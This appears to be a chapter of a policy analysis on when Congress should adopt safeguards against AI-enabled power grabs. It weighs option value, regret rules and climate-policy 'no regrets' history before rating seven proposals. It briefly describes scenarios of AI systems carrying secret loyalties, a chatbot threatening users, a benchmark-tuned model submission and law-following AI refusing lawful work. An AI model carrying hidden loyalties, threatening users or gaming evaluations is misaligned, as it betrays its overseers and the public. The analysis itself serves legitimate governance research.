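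Ball's argument is also about permanence, but it concerns the other mistake. If he is right, an early error can cause a late one, and repealing the rule might not bring back the developers it drove out. However, his argument is about rules that affect who can build AI, and it gives much less reason to avoid a rule about how officials use it. Ball doesn't oppose every rule on developers, either. He opposed California's bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new reasoning models had impressed him.

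Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also warn that regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect. Their example of a premature law is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. This is a mild failure, because a law that no longer affects what people do can stay on the books without doing much harm.

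An obsolete or misdirected AI law could do more harm if legislators believed it had dealt with the problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the European Union's AI Act may have been premature and may commit institutions to the wrong path. The Act took over three years to pass, and it largely does not cover defence or the concentration of power.

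Nuclear power is a more worrying example than home taping, because the rules stayed in force. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy. They think that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear plants could have prevented. That claim is disputable, because it depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under looser rules, and on whether an accident at one of them would have turned the public against the rest. But if it is even partly right, loosening the rules now can't undo those deaths.

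Ball described a smaller cost from his time in government. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request official records, and he said it doesn't treat a question to a chatbot as a private conversation, so young staffers use AI through their personal accounts. In this case, a law meant to make government more open ends up hiding what officials are doing.

These examples are weaker evidence than V-Dem's. Nord and colleagues counted every decline since 1900 that met their thresholds, while Ball, like Winter and Bullock, chose examples to make a point. Someone who favours early rules could choose others, and Winter and Bullock themselves note that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The examples show that a premature rule can last and cause harm, but not how often this happens or how much damage it does on average.

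### Early rules that concentrate power

Some rules last because somebody gains from them. Suppose Congress allowed companies to develop advanced AI only if they first proved it was safe. Winter and Bullock, who oppose such a scheme, compare it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Companies that held a licence would have fewer competitors and would lobby to keep it that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse list using influence to shape regulation in one's own favour among the ways a leading company or country could make a temporary lead permanent.

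A rule can also concentrate power in the government if it gives officials too much discretion. In January 2016 Poland's new ruling party, Law and Justice, passed a law that let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television stations. Over the following months, dozens of journalists, editors and managers lost their jobs. The party lost power in 2023, but Bianchi and colleagues describe how its ally, President Andrzej Duda, used his veto to resist the next government's reform of the Constitutional Tribunal.

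The same difficulty arises under the American constitution. Congress can give a president discretionary power over AI companies by a simple majority, because he will gladly sign the bill, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to take that power back against his will. His opponents may not want to take it back if they expect to win the next election. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema had spoken powerfully for democracy and been jailed by his predecessor before he won the presidency in 2021. His government has since kept opposition parties from organising and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it.

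### When the late error is really harder to undo

A power grab doesn't have to be certain to last for ever to be much worse than a bad rule. Let q be the chance that a successful one is never reversed. If a permanent power grab costs a million and a temporary one costs 100, then

L = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 100

Suppose a safeguard costs 20, removes 30 per cent of the risk and adds no danger of its own. If q, the chance that a power grab is permanent, is zero, the expected loss L is 100 and the safeguard is worth adopting only if the probability of a power grab is above 67 per cent. If q is one in a thousand, L is about 1,100 and the threshold falls to 6 per cent. If q is one in a hundred, the threshold is 0.7 per cent. Critics therefore can't refute the case for acting early by showing that most power grabs would be reversible. They would have to show that permanence is almost impossible.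 The history of autocracies run by people can't establish that, or that q is as high as one in a hundred, because any value of q is a guess about systems that nobody has built.

The asymmetry therefore holds for safeguards that stay easy to correct. These are mostly rules that restrain officials without giving anyone a new power or a protected market. If the Senate draft's requirement that operators be able to interrupt a weapon turned out to be useless, the officers and contractors who found it a nuisance would press for repeal, and few people would resist them. Congress would have wasted some money and time.

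Licensing schemes and broad grants of discretion are hard to undo because the people who benefit from them will defend them. If such a rule helps someone take over the state, adopting it too early is as permanent a mistake as acting too late.

Easy repeal also helps a plotting president who has a loyal majority in Congress. An expiry date on a restraint would make this worse, since he would only have to wait for it to lapse. An expiry date makes more sense for any new power Congress gives the president, because he would then need another majority vote to keep it.

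## When waiting is worth its price

Congress could also postpone the decision and adopt a safeguard once the danger is clearer. Economists developed a theory of such delays in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Waiting lets the city build the road later if it still wants to, while building now destroys old forest that it can't restore.

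Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest is worth either 0 or 18 with equal chances. The forest's average value is 9, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. A planner who first finds out what the forest is worth builds only if it is worth 0. Half the time she gets a road worth 10, and half the time she keeps a forest worth 18, for an average of 14. The extra 4 is the option value, and she should wait if the delay loses her less than that. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

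Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, apply similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory usually can't recover all its money if demand collapses, so it may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable.

The theory favours whichever choice keeps more options open. In these examples that means not building, but in other cases it means acting. If a factory is poisoning a lake, a government can restrict the discharge now and lift the restriction later, but if it does nothing, the fish may die out permanently.

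Most environmental policies are partly hard to undo, and so is some of the damage they prevent. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that these facts have opposite implications for when to act. Power companies can't recover what they spend on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait, but pollution may damage a lake permanently, which is a reason to act now.

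Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A government can spend $2 billion today to end the emissions of a pollutant. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of harm a year, and at $10 the policy isn't worth its cost. Waiting is better by $87 million. That margin is small, and modest changes to the assumptions reverse it. If the pollutant clears from the environment half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million. If the government can recover 90 per cent of the cost by repealing the policy, acting now is better by $98 million.

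The value of waiting in this model depends on how low the harm might turn out to be. When Pindyck widens the range of possible harm from $10–30 to $0–40, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. It rises because a government that had acted early would regret it more if the pollutant proved harmless.

Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than permanent environmental damage. He revisits that result for cases where crossing an avoidable tipping point makes the damage irreversible. A power grab is more like a tipping point than a slow buildup of pollution, because it could remove the legislature that was waiting to decide.

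### Adopting a safeguard now or deciding next year

Suppose Congress can adopt a fully effective safeguard now at a cost of 10. There is a 10 per cent chance that the threat of a power grab is real, and a power grab would cost 200. If Congress waits a year, it will know for certain whether the threat is real, but it may no longer be able to act. Let w be the chance that it can still act then.

Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if there is no threat. If there is one, waiting costs 10 if the window is still open and 200 if it has closed. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

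0.1 × [10w + 200(1 − w)] = 20 − 19w

The expected cost of waiting is less than 10 only if w, the probability that the window stays open, exceeds 10 ÷ 19, or about 53 per cent. Waiting costs 1 if the window is certain to stay open, a saving of 9, and 20 if it is certain to close, twice the cost of the safeguard.

With C, L and p as before, waiting is the cheaper choice if

w > (L − C ÷ p) ÷ (L − C)

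With p still at 10 per cent, w has to exceed these values:

| Loss L | Safeguard costs 10 | Safeguard costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Congress should therefore rarely wait to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard, because waiting saves so little. But if an expensive safeguard costs 20 and the loss is 200, waiting is never the worse choice, even if the window is certain to close.

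The value of w is easy to overestimate. The window matters only if the threat is real, and in that case somebody is probably trying to close it. So w should be the chance that Congress could still act with a plot under way, which is lower than in an ordinary year. Congress would also have to pass the law in time, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. A president who wanted to stop the safeguard could veto it.

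The example also assumes that a year of waiting settles the question. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the uncertainty. Let s be the chance that the year brings a clear answer. If it doesn't, Congress still thinks the threat is 10 per cent likely, and it adopts the safeguard if it can. The expected cost of waiting becomes 20 − (10 + 9s)w. For this to be lower than the expected cost of acting now, w has to exceed 69 per cent if s is 50 per cent, and 82 per cent if s is 25 per cent. If s is zero, waiting can't be better than acting now.

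A longer wait brings more evidence but leaves more time for the window to close. Suppose that after one year s is 50 per cent and w is 90 per cent, while after three years s is 100 per cent and w is 50 per cent. The average loss from waiting one year is about 7. From waiting three years it is 10.5, which is worse than acting at once. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes this problem in pandemics. Closing the borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know enough to be confident, closure may achieve little. Kolt and colleagues think the case for strong intervention in AI could weaken over time in the same way.

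Under the assumptions so far, Congress cannot recover the cost of a safeguard it turns out not to need. If repeal would recover 90 per cent of that cost, acting now would cost only 1.9 on average, and waiting would be better only if w exceeded 95 per cent. Safeguards that are easy to repeal are therefore better candidates for early adoption.

The assumption that the safeguard is fully effective favours acting early. If it removes only 30 per cent of the risk, acting now costs 24 in total, 10 for the safeguard and 14 for the power grabs that succeed anyway, while doing nothing costs 20. Congress should wait, whatever the value of w, and adopt the safeguard only if it learns that the threat is real. With a loss of 2,000, acting now is better again unless w exceeds 85 per cent.

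### Waiting with and without preparation

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option value to argue against passing AI bills. He writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Rinehart thinks a widening gap between technology and the law, though a common complaint, is often a reason to hold back, because in a new market nobody yet knows where the problems will arise. He says regulators have a "regulatory real option", meaning they can use their authority now or keep it in reserve until they know more. He thinks any assessment of a new rule should include the value of that flexibility.

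Rinehart thinks the public already has some protection while lawmakers wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI. Regulators can also use consumer protection law and order product recalls, and courts have decided many cases on discrimination by algorithms. He worries most about hurried state laws. Companies want clear rules because uncertainty is costly for them, but he thinks a bad law passed to reassure them could be worse than no law.

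Pindyck's more general model gives this argument some support. In that model, the government keeps learning and can adopt a policy at any time, and in his base case adoption makes sense only when the expected benefits are more than twice the cost. But Pindyck assumes the government never loses the ability to act, and Rinehart's argument depends on the same assumption. Unlike an investor with a share option, who usually knows when it expires, Congress doesn't know when its option to act will expire, and a plotting president could bring the date forward.

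Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid heavy rules for now, but they want governments to use the time to prepare. They call this strategy "radical optionality" and base it on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing AI and sharing information, and write flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock expect that if governments start only once the danger is unmistakable, it will be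 too late for a proportionate response.

In the example, preparation raises w. Suppose that an unprepared Congress has a 40 per cent chance of acting in time. Waiting then costs 12.4 on average, so acting now is better. If Congress can raise the chance to 80 per cent by spending 1 on preparation, preparing and waiting costs 5.8, less than either acting now or waiting unprepared. But if Rinehart is right that existing law already puts w at 80 per cent, waiting costs only 4.8 without preparation. Spending 1 to raise w to 85 per cent would then save only 0.95.

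Rinehart's list of existing tools is more convincing for faulty products and discrimination than for power grabs. Consumer protection law restrains companies, and the agencies that enforce it are part of the executive. When Bullock (2026) restated the case for preparation in the newsletter AI Frontiers, a reader responded that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president. The commission is one of the regulators Rinehart relies on, and a president who plotted a power grab would control it.

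Winter and Bullock also overstate their case, by arguing that governments should spend almost unlimited money and political capital on preparation because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify it. This is the same argument from unequal costs, and it doesn't help Congress choose which preparations to make. Political capital is scarce even if money isn't, as the 27 laws passed in 2023 suggest. Winter and Bullock also admit that most of the preparation would be redundant if progress in AI levelled off. Bullock acknowledges a further risk that agencies with more capacity to regulate may use it too soon. He replies that the public may suddenly demand regulation anyway, and that companies might then prefer a government that can regulate competently.

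Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence will arrive in time. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Relying on detection works for harms that occur many times, because regulators can learn from early cases how to prevent later ones. It could also work for a president who fills the courts with loyalists, since he does so in public over several years, although his supporters will dispute what it means. But a secret loyalty in a military AI system might give no sign until the plotter used it. Detection also helps only if someone can respond, so Rinehart's preference for it is a reason to build the capacity that Winter and Bullock want.

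Both sides regard rules as hard to undo, but Winter and Bullock think this is true of bans on regulation too. In 2025 Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed it because Congress passes so few laws that it probably wouldn't have repealed the ban or replaced it with federal rules. They grant that conflicting state laws could burden companies, but they consider the burden almost entirely hypothetical so far. They would prefer that Congress wait to see which state laws cause trouble and then override those. A long ban on regulation commits a country just as a licensing scheme does, so someone who values waiting should be wary of both.

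A government that waits also needs some idea of what evidence would prompt it to act. Kolt and colleagues observe that major AI laws and frameworks provide for revision without specifying what information should trigger it. It is unclear, for example, what the European Union would have to learn before adding a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily see this as a flaw, since nobody can specify every contingency in advance. The vagueness is more dangerous when the risk is a power grab, because a president's allies in Congress can always ask for more evidence.

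### Evidence that exists only if the law requires it

Rinehart expects regulators to know more later, but someone has to produce that knowledge. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies have reason not to produce it. They quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A legislature that requires no disclosure until it has evidence may therefore wait a long time for that evidence.

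An uneventful year may not be very informative either. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the one that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Similarly, a year without an attempted coup would give Congress very little evidence about whether a company had hidden a loyalty in its models.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient limits what a company can sell, while requiring a nutrition label only makes it disclose what is in the food. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to require disclosure sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, most of which require developers to document or report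 something. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

In the example, such rules raise s. Suppose w is 80 per cent and, without a disclosure rule, there is only a 25 per cent chance of a clear answer within the year. Waiting then costs 10.2 on average, slightly more than acting at once. If the rule raises the chance to 75 per cent, waiting costs 6.6. Congress should be willing to pay up to 3.4 for the rule, the difference between 6.6 and the 10 it would otherwise spend on the safeguard.

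Collecting evidence also burdens companies, which have to write the reports. Winter and Bullock, who support reporting rules, concede that onerous ones could hold back innovation and that publication can expose trade secrets. But they estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, so the burden may be small. Casper and colleagues add that the leading developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures on their list, such as risk assessments. Making those measures compulsory would therefore add less work for these developers, but it would also produce less new evidence than the number of new duties suggests.

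Critics also fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a good reply if the evidence is balanced, but most of the reports they propose concern risks and incidents. Lawmakers could overestimate the value of a ban if they read only about harms, or underestimate it if they hear only from companies.

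The list has a larger gap for power grabs, because nearly all of the duties fall on the companies that develop AI. Reports from developers could show Congress what a model is capable of, and an independent test might uncover a hidden loyalty. These reports and tests would reveal much less about what a president or a general tells the model to do once the government has bought it. The federal inventory of AI uses covers the armed forces poorly, so Congress could wait for years and learn very little about the officials it most needs to watch.

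## What makes a measure no-regret

Some measures might be worth adopting whatever Congress later learns. If a measure were better than waiting whether or not a power grab threatened, people who want to act early and people who want to wait could both vote for it without first agreeing on how likely a power grab is. Whether any such measure exists depends partly on how strictly one defines "no-regret".

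### Choosing by regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage introduced a rule for choosing between options when you can't say how likely any outcome is. The rule, as Bonanno (2021) explains in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result of the option you chose and the result of the best option given what actually happened.

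Suppose Congress can wait, license advanced AI strictly, or adopt light safeguards that cost little but stop fewer plots than strict licensing. The costs below are invented. When there is a threat, each cost includes both the price of the policy and the damage it fails to prevent.

| | Cost, no threat | Cost, threat | Regret, no threat | Regret, threat | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
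| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Light safeguards | 2 | 60 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

If there is no threat of a power grab, waiting is best, with a loss of 0, and a Congress that chose licensing has a regret of 30. If there is a threat, licensing is best, with a loss of 40, and a Congress that waited has a regret of 60. Light safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, 20, so Savage's rule selects them.

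A more pessimistic rule compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. The worst outcomes are 100, 40 and 60, so Congress would choose licensing. In this example the worst outcome always occurs when there is a threat, so the rule ignores the losses a safeguard causes when there is no threat. Congress would still choose licensing if light safeguards caused no loss without a threat and a loss of 41 with one. It would then risk a needless loss of 30 to reduce the loss under a threat by 1.

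Neither rule uses probabilities, which is useful only if Congress has none. The minimax-regret rule would select light safeguards even if everyone agreed that the chance of a threat was one in a million. If Congress compares average costs instead, light safeguards have the lowest when that chance is between about 5 and 58 per cent. Davidson's estimate of 10 per cent falls in that range, but his estimate of 2 per cent for a world without AI falls below it, where waiting has a lower average cost.

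The answer can also change when somebody adds an option that is then rejected. Suppose a senator proposes replacing officials with AI as fast as possible, which would save 70 if no power grab threatened and cost 200 if one did. Its regret with a threat is 160, so Congress rejects it. But each of the other options now forgoes a saving of 70 if there is no threat. The largest regret becomes 70 for waiting and 72 for light safeguards, so the rule now selects waiting. An opponent of safeguards could therefore defeat them by proposing a reckless option.

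Bonanno addresses a different problem, which is that people often never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. An employer finds out how good her new recruit is, but not how good the other applicants would have been. Bonanno therefore counts regret only when people know that another option would have been better.

Congress would often be in the employer's position, since a quiet period under a licensing scheme doesn't show whether the scheme deterred anyone. No single alternative in the table is cheaper than licensing both with a threat and without one, so on Bonanno's definition Congress would have nothing to regret, though it might have wasted 30. That definition may describe how legislators would feel, but it is a poor way to choose safeguards, because it favors measures whose uselessness nobody can discover. Experiments that Bonanno reviews suggest that people tend to prefer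 options that keep them from finding out what they missed.

### Testing options against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts use a computer to test each option in many possible futures, instead of finding the best option for one forecast. They look for options that do tolerably well in most of those futures, and for the conditions in which each option fails.

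In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) used a simulated lake to compare the strategy with the best expected result, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness. Polluters want to use the lake, but nobody knows how much pollution will make it eutrophic, meaning so rich in nutrients that algae take over, perhaps permanently. One version of robustness gives up some performance under the best guess to depend less on that guess. Another looks for a strategy that meets a minimum standard across a wide range of futures, an approach Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call robust satisficing in *Tough enough?*. The third keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies, and Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be better than an optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options to choose from.

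The comparison with a power grab is imperfect, because a lake doesn't search for weaknesses in the rules that protect it.

We can repeat the exercise on a smaller scale for the three options. As in the first table, licensing prevents 90 per cent of the loss from a power grab and light safeguards prevent 42 per cent. The figures are average costs.

| Loss | Chance of a threat | Waiting | Strict licensing | Light safeguards |
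|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 30.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 31 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 35 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 31 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 80 | 292 |

Light safeguards are the best option in three of the six futures and only slightly worse than waiting in another. They do badly when a power grab is fairly likely and would cause a large loss. Someone who expects that future has good reason to want stronger safeguards.

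The figures for licensing also depend on it adding no danger of its own. With a loss of 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of a threat, the average cost of licensing would reach 60, the same as that of light safeguards, if licensing raised the chance of a successful power grab by only 2 percentage points.

Robust satisficing gives different answers depending on the average cost Congress will accept. With a limit of 80, licensing meets the standard in all six futures and light safeguards meet it in five. With a limit of 20, light safeguards meet it in three and licensing in none. Counting futures also treats them as equally important, which is close to guessing that they are equally likely.

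### When a low-regret measure becomes no-regret

Light safeguards are so far only low-regret. If no power grab threatens, they are worse than waiting by 2, so someone sure there was no threat would rather wait. But suppose they also help agencies find faulty AI systems, and that this is worth 3. Light safeguards would then be no-regret, because they would beat waiting by 1 without a threat and by at least 40 with one. Congress could rule out waiting however likely it thought a threat was.

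This makes light safeguards no-regret relative to waiting, but not relative to licensing. If a power grab threatens, the loss is still 40 under licensing but nearly 60 under light safeguards, so Congress would wish it had chosen licensing. Showing that a measure is no-regret is therefore a reason to choose it over waiting, but not over a stronger measure.

In machine learning, "no-regret" has an unrelated meaning. It describes an algorithm whose average regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero as it makes many decisions in a row.

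The result depends on a small margin. If the help with faulty systems were worth 1 instead of 3, light safeguards would be low-regret again. Estimates of side benefits are rarely that precise, and climate economists have argued about them for decades.

### The dispute over free measures in climate policy

The term became prominent in American climate policy under the first President Bush. In January 1989 his Secretary of State, James Baker, told a 40-nation environmental panel that while scientists worked to understand climate change better, governments' first steps against it should be justified on other grounds (Los Angeles Times, *40-Nation Environmental Panel*). Saving energy, for example, cuts fuel bills as well as emissions. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) presented the administration's proposals in Foreign Policy.

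*Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, by the Environmental Protection Agency officials Hecht and Tirpak, describes what "no regrets" meant in the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty. The United States wanted policies that were "useful in their own right", because the science was uncertain. It also rejected the binding targets and timetables that European countries wanted, largely because of the projected cost to the economy. "No regrets" was thus a reason to begin and also part of an argument against going further. A president who wanted few limits on his own use of AI could likewise accept the least burdensome safeguards and call anything stronger premature.

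In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, defined the term more strictly in *No Regrets Options* as ways of cutting emissions that have negative net costs because their other benefits outweigh their costs. By convention, analysts leave out the benefit of avoiding climate change itself. The equivalent for AI is to ask first whether a safeguard would be worth having if nobody ever attempted a power grab.

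Economists disagreed about whether such options existed, and the IPCC traces much of the disagreement to their methods. "Bottom-up" studies examined how power plants and other parts of the economy operated. They mostly assumed that there was waste to remove, so some emissions cuts saved at least as much money as they cost. "Top-down" studies assumed that the economy was already efficient, so every cut had a net cost.

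The top-down economists were right to ask why nobody has adopted a measure that pays for itself. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points to obstacles such as poor information, badly designed regulation and benefits that markets don't reward. Government agencies face similar obstacles. An agency head pays for a safeguard out of her own budget, while the savings may go to another agency or to the public, and she may prefer not to be watched. Supporters who claim that an AI safeguard costs nothing overall should be able to name the obstacle that has kept agencies from adopting it. If they can't, they have probably missed a cost.

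The IPCC found that studies of no-regret options had usually left out some implementation costs and side effects. An AI safeguard, for example, might require training and extra staff and slow down work, none of which is included in the price of the software.

Analysts can also count too many benefits. Governments could use the revenue from a carbon tax to cut other taxes that distort the economy, and some economists counted the gain as a benefit of climate policy. Others objected that governments should cut those taxes anyway. Similarly, if a safeguard against power grabs also helps an agency catch faulty AI systems, but the agency could catch them more cheaply another way, analysts should credit the safeguard only with what it adds beyond that alternative.

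The IPCC's 2001 assessment mentions a broader definition that climate researchers had not taken up. Under that definition, a no-regrets policy must also not prevent a better one later. A weak law that used up the support in Congress for a stronger one would not qualify, even if it paid for itself. Light safeguards are therefore easier to defend if they leave licensing possible later.

### A test for AI safeguards

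A safeguard against power grabs should meet four conditions to count as no-regret. It should be worth having even if there is no threat of a power grab, and it should lower the risk if there is one. Congress should be able to correct it easily. It should also give no new power to anyone likely to abuse it.

A measure that lowers the risk and has other benefits that outweigh its drawbacks is better than waiting, whether or not there is a threat. A no-regret measure should also be easy to correct, which limits the damage when estimates of those benefits and drawbacks are wrong, as they often are. And it shouldn't give power to a plotter, because that can create the threat it was supposed to prevent. The cost table leaves out this possibility because it assumes that nothing Congress does affects whether the threat exists.

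Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so giving any of them a new power should count against a measure. A measure is low-regret if it meets the other conditions but has small downsides when there is no threat. A measure that gives a likely abuser substantial new power is neither no-regret nor low-regret, even if adopting it takes no money or effort.

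A safeguard should be easy to correct, but the person it restrains shouldn't be able to remove it alone. Forethought notes that leaders can't unilaterally remove some safeguards, including government oversight and limits on use that developers build into the AI system. Congress should look for rules that it can easily amend but that a president can't switch off alone.

### Seven proposals

Nobody has measured most of the costs and benefits of the seven proposals below, so the entries are judgements.

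| Proposal | Pays its way without a threat | Lowers the risk | Cheap to correct | No new power for a likely abuser | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation capacity | Yes, if modest | Somewhat | Yes | If Congress has its own | No-regret |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably | While people do the work | Yes | Yes | Probably no-regret |
| Reporting duties | Not quite | Indirectly | Yes | If Congress sees the reports | Low-regret |
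| AI required to follow the law | Perhaps | Partly | Mostly | Depends who interprets the law | Low-regret at best |
| Licensing | No | Perhaps | No | No | Neither |
| Wider emergency powers | Appears to | Only against companies | No | No | Neither |
| Single national AI project | No | Depends on the design | No | No | Neither |

Government evaluation capacity, meaning staff and equipment for testing AI, has the clearest benefits even if nobody attempts a power grab, because agencies already buy AI and need to know whether it works. Sarma and colleagues report that outside testers often find substantially lower scores than developers publish. Meta once submitted to a public ranking a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the version it released. Agencies that tested products themselves would be less likely to overpay for them, and the same staff could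 look for hidden loyalties in systems meant for the military.

The expense would continue as long as AI keeps improving, because tests go out of date. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since then, many leading models have scored so similarly that MMLU barely distinguishes them, and evaluators have to keep writing new tests.

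Winter and Bullock admit that most of their preparations would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but their programme covers much more than evaluation capacity, so the admission does not show that evaluation capacity would be redundant. A testing office large enough for the AI systems agencies now buy would still be useful if progress stalled. One built for far more capable systems might not be, so it would be low-regret rather than no-regret.

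Forethought wants both the legislature and the executive to have technical expertise. If testers worked only for a president who was plotting a power grab, and they found that a model was secretly loyal to the president, they would report this to the president. Also, if only a few officials could test the strongest models without the usual restrictions, those officials would have the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

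Whistleblower protection is useful even if nobody attempts a power grab, because workers who can safely report a secret loyalty in an AI system can also report a dangerous fault or a fraudulent invoice. Investigating mistaken reports costs money, and some disclosures would harm national security. But the protection gives power mainly to employees, who are poorly placed to take over a state, and Congress could narrow it if it caused problems.

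Whistleblower protection is more useful against a power grab when the plot needs more people. Engineers ordered to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system could report it. But Forethought describes plotters who use AI to develop autonomous weapons without employing any humans who might object. Congress should therefore adopt the protection while AI companies still have large staffs. It should also let employees report to someone outside their chain of command, because reporting to a superior would be useless if that superior were the plotter.

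Reporting duties are slightly harder to justify. Winter and Bullock note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has requirements similar to those in the California and New York laws on catastrophic risk. Reports could also usefully cover how much of a company's research AI now does, because Forethought's most serious scenarios begin once executives no longer need their engineers. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to measure this, but each may be reluctant to publish alone, for fear of competitors and regulators. Supporters can point to this reluctance as an obstacle of the kind the IPCC describes, since a duty on all the companies would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone.

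Companies bear most of the cost of a reporting duty and the public gets most of the benefit, so the duty could be worth having even if every company opposed it. But if nobody ever attempts a power grab, the duty will have cost a little more than it returned, because some reports will have few other uses. Congress should also receive the reports. If only the executive saw them, a president plotting a power grab could learn which company had the strongest systems while his opponents could not.

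Requiring government AI to follow the law could prevent accidental breaches of privacy or spending rules. It seems like a no-regret measure because the government is already supposed to follow the law, but a system that misreads a statute may refuse lawful work. Forethought expects some pressure for law-following AI even without new legislation, especially in the military, so the requirement may add less than it seems to.

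Requiring AI systems to follow the law would stop some open abuses but leave important gaps. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company want a system to follow ethical rules as well as the law. Management refuses because the rules would reduce productivity, and the system later obeys an order to insert secret loyalties because the order is legal. Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems used for research also refuse to insert such loyalties. In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks on legality, and the courts allow it. If the president's own lawyers decided what the law meant for these systems, the requirement would strengthen his control over them. The requirement is low-regret only if courts or another independent body can correct those interpretations.

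Licensing fails the test because it is costly and hard to reverse, and because it protects established companies from competition. Winter and Bullock argue that a strict version, which approved only systems already proven safe, would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries risks. They also doubt that restricting research in democracies would reduce the overall danger while authoritarian states continued theirs. Licensing had the lowest average cost in two of the six futures above, so someone who expects one of those two could still reasonably want Congress to adopt it. But unlike supporters of a no-regret measure, they have to argue that the threat is likely and serious.

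Wider emergency powers seem to do little harm by comparison, but only if we assume that a president would never invent an emergency. Congress could let the president take control of any AI system that somebody was using to attack the state. This might stop a coup by a company, and if no attack came, the unused power would do almost no harm. But a president could declare that his opponents were planning a coup, take over the leading systems and use them himself. A power only to switch systems off would be safer, though he could still use it against companies or newspapers that opposed him.

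A single national AI project would concentrate power even further. Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the government bar private companies from transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own programme, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. If transformative AI turned out to be decades away, much of the money would be wasted, and the government couldn't easily recreate the companies it had displaced. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

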